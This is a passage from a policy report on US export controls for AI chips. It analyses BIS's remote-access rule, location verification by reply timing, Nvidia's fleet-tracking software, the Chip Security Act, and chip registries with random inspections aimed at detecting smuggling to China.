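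None of the sites exceeds the threshold in section 744.24. A server maker that receives complete and accurate customer records from all three sites would find a Chinese customer below the threshold at each one. If the developer trains a separate model at each site, the sites clearly aren't linked.

The case is more complicated if the developer splits one training run across all three sites, which cloud providers already find hard to detect. The sites would then exchange updates over the internet. BIS could argue that they share a workload "as a unified whole" and have become linked. The developer could reply that the three operators share nothing and that only its own program connects them. BIS's reference to digital links favours the first argument, but the operators would have to know about the link, and each sees only its own part of the traffic.

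An older rule may cover cases that the new one misses. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted-country company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and that test has no minimum size. A site with only 757 H100s, all rented to the Beijing developer, would therefore need a licence. To avoid that requirement, each site would need at least 1,514 H100s, with at least half of them in use by customers from elsewhere.

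Together, the tests make small data centres that serve only Chinese customers a poor way to evade the rules. A customer can still evade them by using a small share of each of several larger data centres. If a court rejects BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the small data centres will also become usable for evasion again.

### A reseller with a barred client

Now suppose that, instead of renting chips itself, the Beijing developer hires a Singapore company, owned entirely by Singaporeans, to train a model. The Singapore company rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand, runs the training and sends the weights to Beijing.

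Section 744.24 covers this arrangement, because the preamble expressly includes a customer that trains models for a restricted-country company. The rental is nearly 32 million TPP, well above the limit. The Thai data centre's operator needs a licence if it knows what the chips are for.

The checks are much less likely to reveal the developer, because they cover who owns and controls the data centre's customers, and the developer is only a client of the Singapore company. To find the developer, the data centre would have to ask whom its customer works for, and the server maker would have to ask whether the data centre had done so. Payments from China that match the rental bills would be a useful clue, but the Thai data centre receives payments only from Singapore.

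So BIS has forbidden the arrangement without requiring a check that would reliably detect it. A cautious data centre operator can require customers to promise in their contracts not to train models for companies from restricted countries. That won't stop a dishonest reseller, but the reseller would have to lie in writing. The clause may also deter an honest reseller that had never considered that serving Chinese clients could raise export-control issues.

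### Did the 2023 rule already forbid renting?

The most disputed passage concerns how an existing licence requirement applied before the new rule. Since 2023, the EAR have required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to the new preamble, this requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips going to such companies as recipients or end users. BIS says it also covered chips bought on their behalf and chips for a data centre where one such company was the only remote user or accounted for more than half the compute. BIS adds that companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

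The National Law Review article on the toaster treats this as a retroactive ban on all such renting, which goes further than BIS did. Under BIS's reading, a Chinese customer with 30 per cent of a Malaysian data centre's capacity caused no violation before November 2026. ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 chips that Aolani would buy for it looks much more likely to have caused one, if the deal went ahead as reported.

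BIS can point to the word "for", which naturally covers servers that a company buys only because ByteDance has agreed to use them. The 2009 opinion doesn't rule out this reading, because it addressed selling computing capacity, not shipping servers.

The history favours the view that BIS did not already have power over remote access by the largest customers. When BIS requested comments on cloud access in 2023, the trade association SIIA (2024) warned in its reply that overlapping regulations "likely would undermine U.S. leadership". In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still reported that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if it already had that power over the largest customers.

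The new document is hard to reconcile with the claim. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes it as "imposing restrictions" on remote access. These descriptions don't strictly contradict the claim, because an agency can extend a rule that already covered some remote access. But a company that read the old rule narrowly can quote both phrases in its defence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

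This matters to any data centre whose main tenant was Chinese. If it applies for a licence by 17 February, it describes to BIS an arrangement that BIS considers to have been illegal since 2023. If it discloses a violation, it concedes a point that it might win in court. If it does neither, it may lose its supply of chips. This is a problem for the rule, which depends on the records of honest operators, because they have the most to lose from applying.

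### Chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres on American soil, because the chips in them haven't been exported and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Under this rule, a Beijing company that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia without one.

Chinese rentals of chips in Virginia are less worrying in some ways, because US courts have power over an American provider and the government can demand its records or order it to cut off a customer. Heim and Egan preferred to keep Chinese customers on American clouds for much the same reason. But BIS justifies the rule by what customers could do with the trained model, which doesn't depend on where the chips were. If Chinese companies move their rentals to the United States, the rule will have made those rentals easier for the government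 to monitor without reducing the companies' access to chips.

### Authority and enforcement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. Before the rule appeared, Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued that controlling remote access would depart from long-standing policy and that it was wrong to call remote access a loophole. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

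BIS has a strong legal case for requiring a licence to ship new servers, because that is an ordinary export control with a condition on how the servers are used. Its case is weaker when an operator changes tenants. The EAR count a change of end use or end user as an in-country transfer, but a court might question whether a server has been transferred if it stays in the same rack under the same owner. The case is weakest for services that began before the rule, because nothing about them has changed.

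BIS may not need to win that last argument. Its stated penalty for an operator that ignores the February deadline is to restrict future exports, which it can do by refusing licences. This gives operators a reason to comply if they plan to expand or need to replace broken chips, but less of one if they already have all the hardware they want.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must nonetheless process licences under the rule and investigate violations of it.

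The law firms first advised industry to review customer records and use the comment period. Morrison Foerster suggested commenting in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Moonshot, a customer, dropped its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement. Malaysia responded in part by asking for a list of chip importers. The new licence applications and monthly reports will give the US government much of that information, which it could share with Malaysia.

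### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle whether BIS has authority over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), sponsored by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate under the 2018 act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for remote access itself and penalise companies that provided it without one.

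The bill gives BIS a power but leaves the agency to decide how to use it, so it has no equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP limit. It would also let BIS address the cases where the present rule is weakest. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the bill as covering foreign persons' access, through the internet or the cloud, to items subject to the EAR. Chips in Virginia are subject to the EAR even though nobody has exported them, so BIS could restrict who rents them without having to describe a new tenant as a transfer of hardware.

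The bill had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed it on 18 November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

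## Checking where a chip is: location verification

The remote access rule depends on companies' records, which can be wrong about the hardware as well as the customer. On paper, the Super Micro servers were in Southeast Asia when, according to prosecutors, many had already gone to China. Location verification uses technical methods to check where a chip is after its sale. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly the chip replies to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply must come from nearby.

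### How a reply time limits distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how this could work for AI chips. The scheme uses trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the signature, and the landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives. The challenge is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and a valid signature shows that a device with the right key answered after receiving the challenge.

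If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at v kilometres per second, then:

distance ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second and the signal covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 100 km.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the owner had a radio link as fast as light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 750 km away.

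The reply rules out China but doesn't show which country the chip is in. The area within 500 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The southern tip of Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is farther, so any reply within 20 milliseconds excludes both.

An owner who wants to mislead the landmark can add delay but can't remove the travel time. Let d be the straight-line distance, L the length of the route the signal takes, and h all other delay, including any time for which the owner holds the reply back. Then:

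t = 2L ÷ v + h, so v × t ÷ 2 = L + v × h ÷ 2

The route can't be shorter than the straight line, and h can't be negative, so the calculated limit is never less than the true distance, d. An owner who adds delay only raises the limit, while a better connection brings it closer to d.

A slow reply is therefore ambiguous. If a reply reaches the Singapore landmark after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen with a good connection or in Johor with a bad one. IAPS suggests setting a maximum reply time. A chip that takes longer fails the check because it hasn't shown that it is outside a restricted country, so adding delay can't help it pass. With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them.

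### Why an honest chip can fail

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Congestion adds further delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also points out.

Some connections are too slow for the calculation to be useful. In the figures IAPS used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. After trying the strictest version of the test on real reply times, IAPS thought that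 chips that were where their owners said they were might fail it more than half the time.

An operator can reduce these failures by putting landmarks closer to the chips or by calibrating the system to normal traffic. An unsigned plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the calibration. The landmarks start by timing messages to each other, which shows how far traffic usually travels in a given time. Each landmark then measures a chip's response time about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, which contains the least unnecessary delay.

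Calibration gives a smaller area but a weaker guarantee because, unlike the physical limit, it assumes that the chip's connection is about as slow as everyone else's. A chip with an unusually fast private line can therefore seem closer to a landmark than it is.

How much this matters depends on geography. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within about 20 milliseconds can't be in Hainan, so a data centre in nearby Johor has plenty of time to answer even over a poor connection. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS thinks several landmarks each would be enough for Africa, Australia, Western Europe and the Americas, but that East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each large city or district.

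### Satellite positioning and network addresses

This method has an error of many kilometres. Phones find their position far more precisely, but their methods usually serve an owner who wants the right answer, and a chip's owner may want to hide its location. The table gives the typical errors of the main alternatives, as reported by IAPS.

| Method | Typical error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
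| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3 to 100 metres | The owner can feed the receiver false signals |
| Nearby phone masts | 50 to 500 metres in cities | The chip needs an antenna, and the networks have a poor security record |
| Reply times to landmarks | 10 to 1,000 km | Precision requires many trusted landmarks |

Civilian GPS signals have no protection against imitation. University of Texas researchers once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and its instruments showed nothing wrong. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals also often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Receivers can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. The unsigned plan suggests using these signals near sensitive borders, but the data centre would have to install antennas.

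A network address is even weaker evidence of location. Websites guess a visitor's location by looking up the address in a table. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) noted that people can evade such tables with a proxy, a server elsewhere that forwards their traffic. A proxy doesn't help against a reply-time limit, because forwarding the message makes the reply take longer.

### What the tests have found

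In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested how closely reply times could locate GPUs they rented as ordinary customers. They compared the results with the provider's claimed location and a set of false locations.

| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Tightest limit from one landmark | Result for the claimed site | False sites excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
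| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Possible | 9 of 10 |
| V100 GPU | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 GPU | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

Alpay and Alpay report excluding nine of 11 false sites for Sofia, but their list of 11 includes Sofia itself. The two sites they couldn't exclude were Sofia and Reykjavik.

The precision depended mostly on how close the nearest landmark was. One landmark received the B200's reply after 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that landmark. The landmarks belonged to RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. One of the 169 that responded reported a reply time impossibly short for its registered position. Alpay and Alpay discarded that landmark, because a single landmark with a wrong position can rule out the chip's true location.

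These results show how well timing can locate a computer, which is only part of verifying where a chip is. The timed replies for the B200 came from the machine's network port, and no chip signed a challenge. Nearly all the false sites in the Sofia test were on other continents, so the test provides little evidence about whether timing can tell neighbouring countries apart. The results also don't show how well timing works against cheating, because no one tried to cheat.

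Earlier studies located ordinary internet computers with similar precision. The unsigned plan cites one with a median error under 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another with comparable results in the United States using 450.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a "rudimentary version" of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100 AI chip, but give no error figure. They think the method could be in use within about a year. They judge its likely effectiveness to be high, though nobody has yet run it at scale against smugglers.

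### Keys, landmarks and silent chips

The calculation locates the signing key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't leave the chip. If someone copied the key to a machine in Malaysia, that machine could respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its current protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key in future hardware.

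Tee and Happel would replace the key with a fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. The order differs from chip to chip and also changes with a number that the landmark supplies, so an owner can't store one answer and reuse it.

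The program ran 480 times on 24 H200s. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. The tests have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same when a chip ages, is moved or runs at a different temperature, or whether they remain distinct among thousands of chips.

Timing is a harder problem for this approach. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of that. If the program's running time varies by 1 per cent, or the owner can make it run 1 per cent faster, the landmark can no longer distinguish the two cities. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time must be consistent and that nobody should be able to shorten it. Signing with a key avoids this problem because it takes far less time.

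The landmarks must also be trustworthy. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method that still works when a large share of the participants cheat. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give more precise results there, but that country's government could compromise them more easily.

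Finally, the chip has to be switched on and connected, so the method can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Some of Megaspeed's hardware in Malaysia was still in boxes when Nvidia's team visited. A location check can't distinguish a boxed chip from one running offline in Shanghai, because neither responds.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check is informative only if someone expected a response. A regulator could expect one from a chip that a registry lists in a working data centre. It would have had no reason to expect one from the chips that Hsu bought in Texas, because on paper they were an ordinary domestic sale. Location checks would have been more useful against the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because an empty casing can't sign a challenge even if someone has moved a real server's serial-number sticker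 onto it.

A correct reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. The servers in the hard-drive case would have passed every check because they were in Malaysia, where they were supposed to be.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built a version of this system. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had demonstrated it privately. The software estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, and relies on security functions in the company's recent GPUs. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking into supporting two older generations.

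Location reporting is one feature of a broader management tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The data centre installs a program that collects readings from its GPUs and sends them to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the readings include power use, temperature, how busy the chips are and how well the connections between them work. Operators can use them to find faulty connections or overheating. Jacobs writes that the tool can pinpoint each GPU, although delay measurements alone can only narrow its location to an area.

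The software can't switch a chip off, and customers can inspect its code. It was optional at launch, and Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it, as a smuggler would.

In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. Companies that refused would therefore miss out on partners' priority access to chips. It was unclear whether existing partners also had to enrol.

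On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026). For scale, BIS had approved the sale of almost nine times as many chips to Chinese buyers alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that don't comply. The article describes the measure as a hardware installation, but Fleet Intelligence is software.

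Reports differ on who sees the locations. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when its chips appear in a forbidden region. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren*, the tool lets providers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. If only the provider holds the data between audits, servers could leave in January and nobody outside the company would know until an audit in June.

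The requirement would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, but it doesn't cover buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as Flying Tiger in Taiwan. Even a company that must use the tool could leave it off the servers it means to divert. To catch this, someone would have to notice that the dashboard shows fewer chips than the company bought. Nvidia's sales records are not enough for that when another firm built and sold the servers.

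### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would make the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism in advanced chips before any export, reexport or in-country transfer, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version.

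PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the Senate text, which would give companies 180 days to add a location verification mechanism. Licence holders would have to tell the Commerce Department if a product had been diverted, tampered with, or found somewhere other than the place named in the licence. Stronger protections would follow in stages.

The bill doesn't prescribe the delay method. Avellar and Grunewald quote it as requiring techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says the bill's definition covers physical checks as well as software. This flexibility makes the deadline easier to meet, but it might also let an exporter satisfy the law with occasional site visits, which an owner can prepare for, as in the Super Micro case.

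The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks' website, reported that senators planned to include it in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill, so adding to it is a good way to pass measures that might not get a vote of their own. The item warned that much was still in flux, and in September Avellar and Grunewald still described the act as under consideration. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

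The executive branch has shown interest in location verification but has not imposed a general requirement. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to "explore" using location features. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule went further. One of its special authorisations for foreign data centres, since withdrawn, required location verification and mentioned the delay method as an option, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

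IFP argues that chipmakers have little reason to add location verification voluntarily, since they profit indirectly from smuggling. It proposes encouraging them by applying lighter export controls to chips that can verify their location, especially in countries with a smuggling problem. A supplier to Malaysia might then avoid a licence requirement by selling chips with the feature. The approach makes sense only if the feature works well enough to replace the licence, and the tests so far don't establish that it does.

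### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that a location feature would make chips less secure, including those that American and allied customers use. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that recent chips can already prove their identity, and that adding location through a software update would introduce no new hardware weakness.

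That answers only part of the objection, because software can have weaknesses too. The unsigned plan notes that firewalls usually block landmarks' messages, so a data centre would have to open a path for them. A path that carries only signed replies is a modest risk. The risk would be much greater if a failed check could also disable the chip, an option that IAPS and the unsigned plan both discuss. A network fault, or an attacker who imitated one, might then shut down a lawful data centre. The unsigned plan would require thorough testing before any penalties became automatic, and suspicious readings over hours or days before a chip was investigated.

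Cost is a weaker objection. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the price in Megaspeed's contracts, $12.5 million would buy fewer than four racks of Blackwell chips. Neither estimate seems to include staff to follow up failed checks, who could be the larger expense if chips that are where they should be fail as often as IAPS feared.

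The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says trade associations have called location verification untested and asked for years of further review. It responds that Nvidia itself described software-based location checks as feasible. Nvidia has since released a product, but helping a cooperative operator keep track of its GPUs is easier than catching one that lies about where they are.

Whether tampering defeats the purpose of location verification depends on who does it. IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter companies with a reputation to protect, and probably also shell companies that will spend money on evasion but don't want to be caught. A government that doesn't mind being caught could get round it, though at some expense and with some risk of mistakes. IAPS compares the system to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. The comparison is fair for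 small smugglers, but less reassuring if a few well-organised buyers account for most of the diverted chips.

Some data centres keep their most sensitive machines "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, so chips there can't respond to a landmark server. Exempting these sites would give smugglers an obvious excuse for chips that don't respond, but forcing the sites to connect would remove the protection that the air gap provides. Physical inspection is the natural substitute, and the bill's broad definition may allow it.

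Customers may also dislike having their chips report to an American company. The delay method reveals little, since a data centre's approximate location is rarely a secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a device could reveal even less, by measuring its own distance from a landmark and certifying only that it is in a permitted area. Nvidia's tool collects much more, including power use and chip activity. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training jobs from similar readings, so a customer could reasonably ask what else Nvidia might learn from them. A tool that reported only identity and location would be easier to defend to customers.

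The most prominent complaint came from China's cybersecurity regulator, which in 2025 questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied it. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks are possible without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. Outsiders can test that claim for Nvidia's monitoring program, because its code is open, but not for the chip itself.

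China's suspicion makes little difference to smuggled chips, whose owners wouldn't install the software anyway. It matters more for lawful sales of the H200, because Beijing was already reluctant to let its companies buy American chips. It could also make buyers in other countries hesitate. The CAIS Action Fund expects location verification to increase exports overall, because a government that can see where chips are has less reason to restrict sales to entire countries.

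## Counting chips: registries, inspections and informants

Inspectors can check chips that are still boxed and so can't respond to a location check. But it is hard to know which boxes to open, because BIS has no reliable record of where exported AI chips should be. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would keep the registry and inspect a small random sample of the chips.

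### What the registry would record

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, July 2023) suggested an earlier version, in which sellers would register each sale under the chip's unique factory-assigned ID. Sellers would also tell BIS about second-hand sales and lost or destroyed chips.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft regulations for a lighter version. Companies would report changes of owner or location that involve a foreign party or place, once more than 100 controlled items had changed hands or moved within three months. Moves between two buildings of the same company would count. By the end of the following month, whoever owned the items before the transfer would email BIS a spreadsheet with each item's serial number, the new owner's name and address, the operator of the new site, and whether the item was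 lost.

CNAS thinks BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget. But the threshold meant to exempt small traders would also exempt small smugglers. The defendants in Taiwan allegedly delivered 74 servers, which would fall below it if each server counts as one item. The draft names only one classification number, 4A090, but BIS classifies some AI servers under other numbers. The database also wouldn't record a Chinese company renting the chips, because a lease doesn't change who owns them.

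The larger weakness is that a registry relies on smugglers to report their own transfers. Hsu misdescribed his goods on export declarations and would probably not have given BIS accurate records. A registry is more useful once chips have been smuggled. When a chip turns up in Shanghai, investigators can use its serial number to identify the last registered owner, who must explain why no transfer was reported. Gigabyte could trace the rack in Shanghai only as far as its own Malaysian customer.

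### How BIS would draw the sample

Under the 2023 plan, BIS would pick IDs from the registry at random every two weeks and notify the owners. The cheapest inspections would be by post. The owner would remove the chip and send it at short notice to one of 30 offices of the US Commercial Service, which helps American exporters abroad. Staff would scan the ID, look for tampering, check from the courier's receipt that the parcel came from the right place, and return the chip within a day or two. CNAS estimates the cost at about $200 per chip, plus about $11 million a year for staff, equipment and spare chips.

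CNAS estimates that data centres already replace 5 per cent of their chips each year because of failures, or 100 in every 2,000. The inspections would add about one more chip to that 100. This comparison applies better to servers with removable GPUs than to newer racks that join 72 chips in one machine.

If a chip doesn't arrive, or shows signs of tampering, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners and visit their premises. It could also issue a temporary denial order, which would stop the owner from buying more controlled chips during the investigation.

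The sampling works as follows. Suppose a share f of the registered chips is missing. A chip picked at random is in its proper place with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all in place with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, the probability that a random sample of 59 includes at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. The table gives the sample size needed for the same confidence when fewer chips are missing.

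| Share missing | Missing chips in a stock of 1 million | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

The required sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so 59 chips are enough for a stock of 10,000 or 10 million if 5 per cent are missing. But governments worry about the absolute number missing, because a developer needs a certain number of chips to train a large model. CNAS set out to detect the loss of 10,000 chips with 90 per cent confidence. In a stock of 1 million, its estimate for 2023, that takes 229 inspections, or about 460 a year if repeated every six months. When the stock reaches 10 million, 10,000 chips are 0.1 per cent of it, and BIS needs ten times as many inspections.

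Inspections designed to detect the loss of 10,000 chips would miss many smaller losses. The developer in the hard-drive case, for example, rented about 2,400 chips. To detect a loss of that size from a stock of 1 million, BIS would have to inspect about 960 chips every six months.

Detection also takes time. A programme of 460 inspections a year draws about 18 chips each fortnight. If 10,000 of 1 million chips disappear just after one draw, the next draw has a 17 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The cumulative chance passes 50 per cent after about eight weeks and reaches 90 per cent after six months, by which time someone may have trained a model on the missing chips.

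A missing chip does not prove smuggling, since owners also lose chips or scrap them without telling anyone. If that happens to one registered chip in 1,000, about one in five samples of 229 chips will include at least one that is missing for innocent reasons. BIS would need enough investigators to follow up every missing chip.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the inspector notices whenever the sample includes a missing chip. If 5 per cent of chips are missing and the owner can fool the inspector half the time, a sample of 59 has only a 78 per cent chance of detecting a missing chip, and BIS needs a sample of 119 to get back to 95 per cent. If the owner can always fool the inspector, a larger sample doesn't help.

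One way to deceive inspectors is to substitute other hardware, as with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The CNAS plan includes a plug-in scanner as well as a camera. An empty casing wouldn't respond to the scanner, but a cheaper working chip might, so the inspector also has to confirm the chip's model.

A copied serial number fools an inspector who only reads labels. For example, a device bearing the copied number could sit in Malaysia, where the original chip is registered, while the original runs in Shenzhen. BIS would discover the duplicate only if it came across both. The 2025 draft therefore calls for the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device.

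Inspection by post always gives the owner advance notice, and so time to fetch a chip from China. Asking for a particular ID helps, because a borrowed chip has the wrong one. CNAS assumes that getting a chip out of China before the deadline would be impractical or easy to detect, but that is optimistic for a single chip, since a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours. BIS could set a very short deadline, but an honest data centre needs time to find the chip, shut down the server and pack it.

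The hardest problem is that chips can be diverted after an inspection. CNAS (2025) describes a case that The Information reconstructed from interviews and procurement documents. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped it set up a local shell company with a website and email address, then rented data centre space to house the GPUs in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the GPUs went to China. An inspector who visited in those weeks would have found every chip in place, with the right serial number. Only a later visit could have revealed the fraud, so CNAS wants continuous monitoring of approved buyers instead of a single check.

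Checking many chips in only a few servers also weakens the sample. To save time, an inspector might open eight servers and examine 59 of the 64 chips inside. But smugglers usually ship whole servers, so this is in effect a sample of eight. If 5 per cent of the servers are missing, the inspector has a 34 per cent chance of detecting the loss, compared with 95 per cent if the 59 chips were chosen at random from all the servers.

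### End-use checks today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs no such programme, but it carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 1,000 in 2021, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. These figures cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. On CNAS's figures, a stock of 10 million AI chips would alone need about 5,000 inspections a year.

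Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. There were only 11 of these officers in 2025, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). If those 11 did all of that work, each made almost 150 checks a year, besides investigating violations and advising local companies. CNAS reported in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes almost all the third countries in the main smuggling cases.

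The number of export control officers abroad has probably risen since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65, though the 25 may include officials other than export control officers.

BIS's enforcement budget has also grown, although the published figures may not all count the same things. CNAS gives $55 million for fiscal 2024, and *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) gives $87 million for 2025. Kessler gives $122 million and 299 positions for 2026, and requested $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) reports that most of the new positions would be in the United States, including 290 for agents.

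Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, argues that the spending pays for itself. In fiscal 2025 his unit's work led to $192 million in penalties and $81 million in forfeitures, more than three times what the unit cost. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from one American company, Cadence Design Systems, for exports of chip-design tools. This is good evidence for hiring people to investigate large American firms, but much weaker evidence that visits to Malaysian data centres would pay for themselves, since a shell company there may have no money to pay a fine. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

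However many officers the United States posts abroad, they have no police powers there and can enter a data centre only if its owner and the host government allow it. Singapore has cooperated, and its police accompanied US officials to a Megaspeed site in 2025. In 2023 CNAS suggested that the United States train local officers in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan to run their own checks, perhaps as part of a trade deal. These officers could have legal powers that US officials lack, but the checks would work only if their governments wanted to find the chips.

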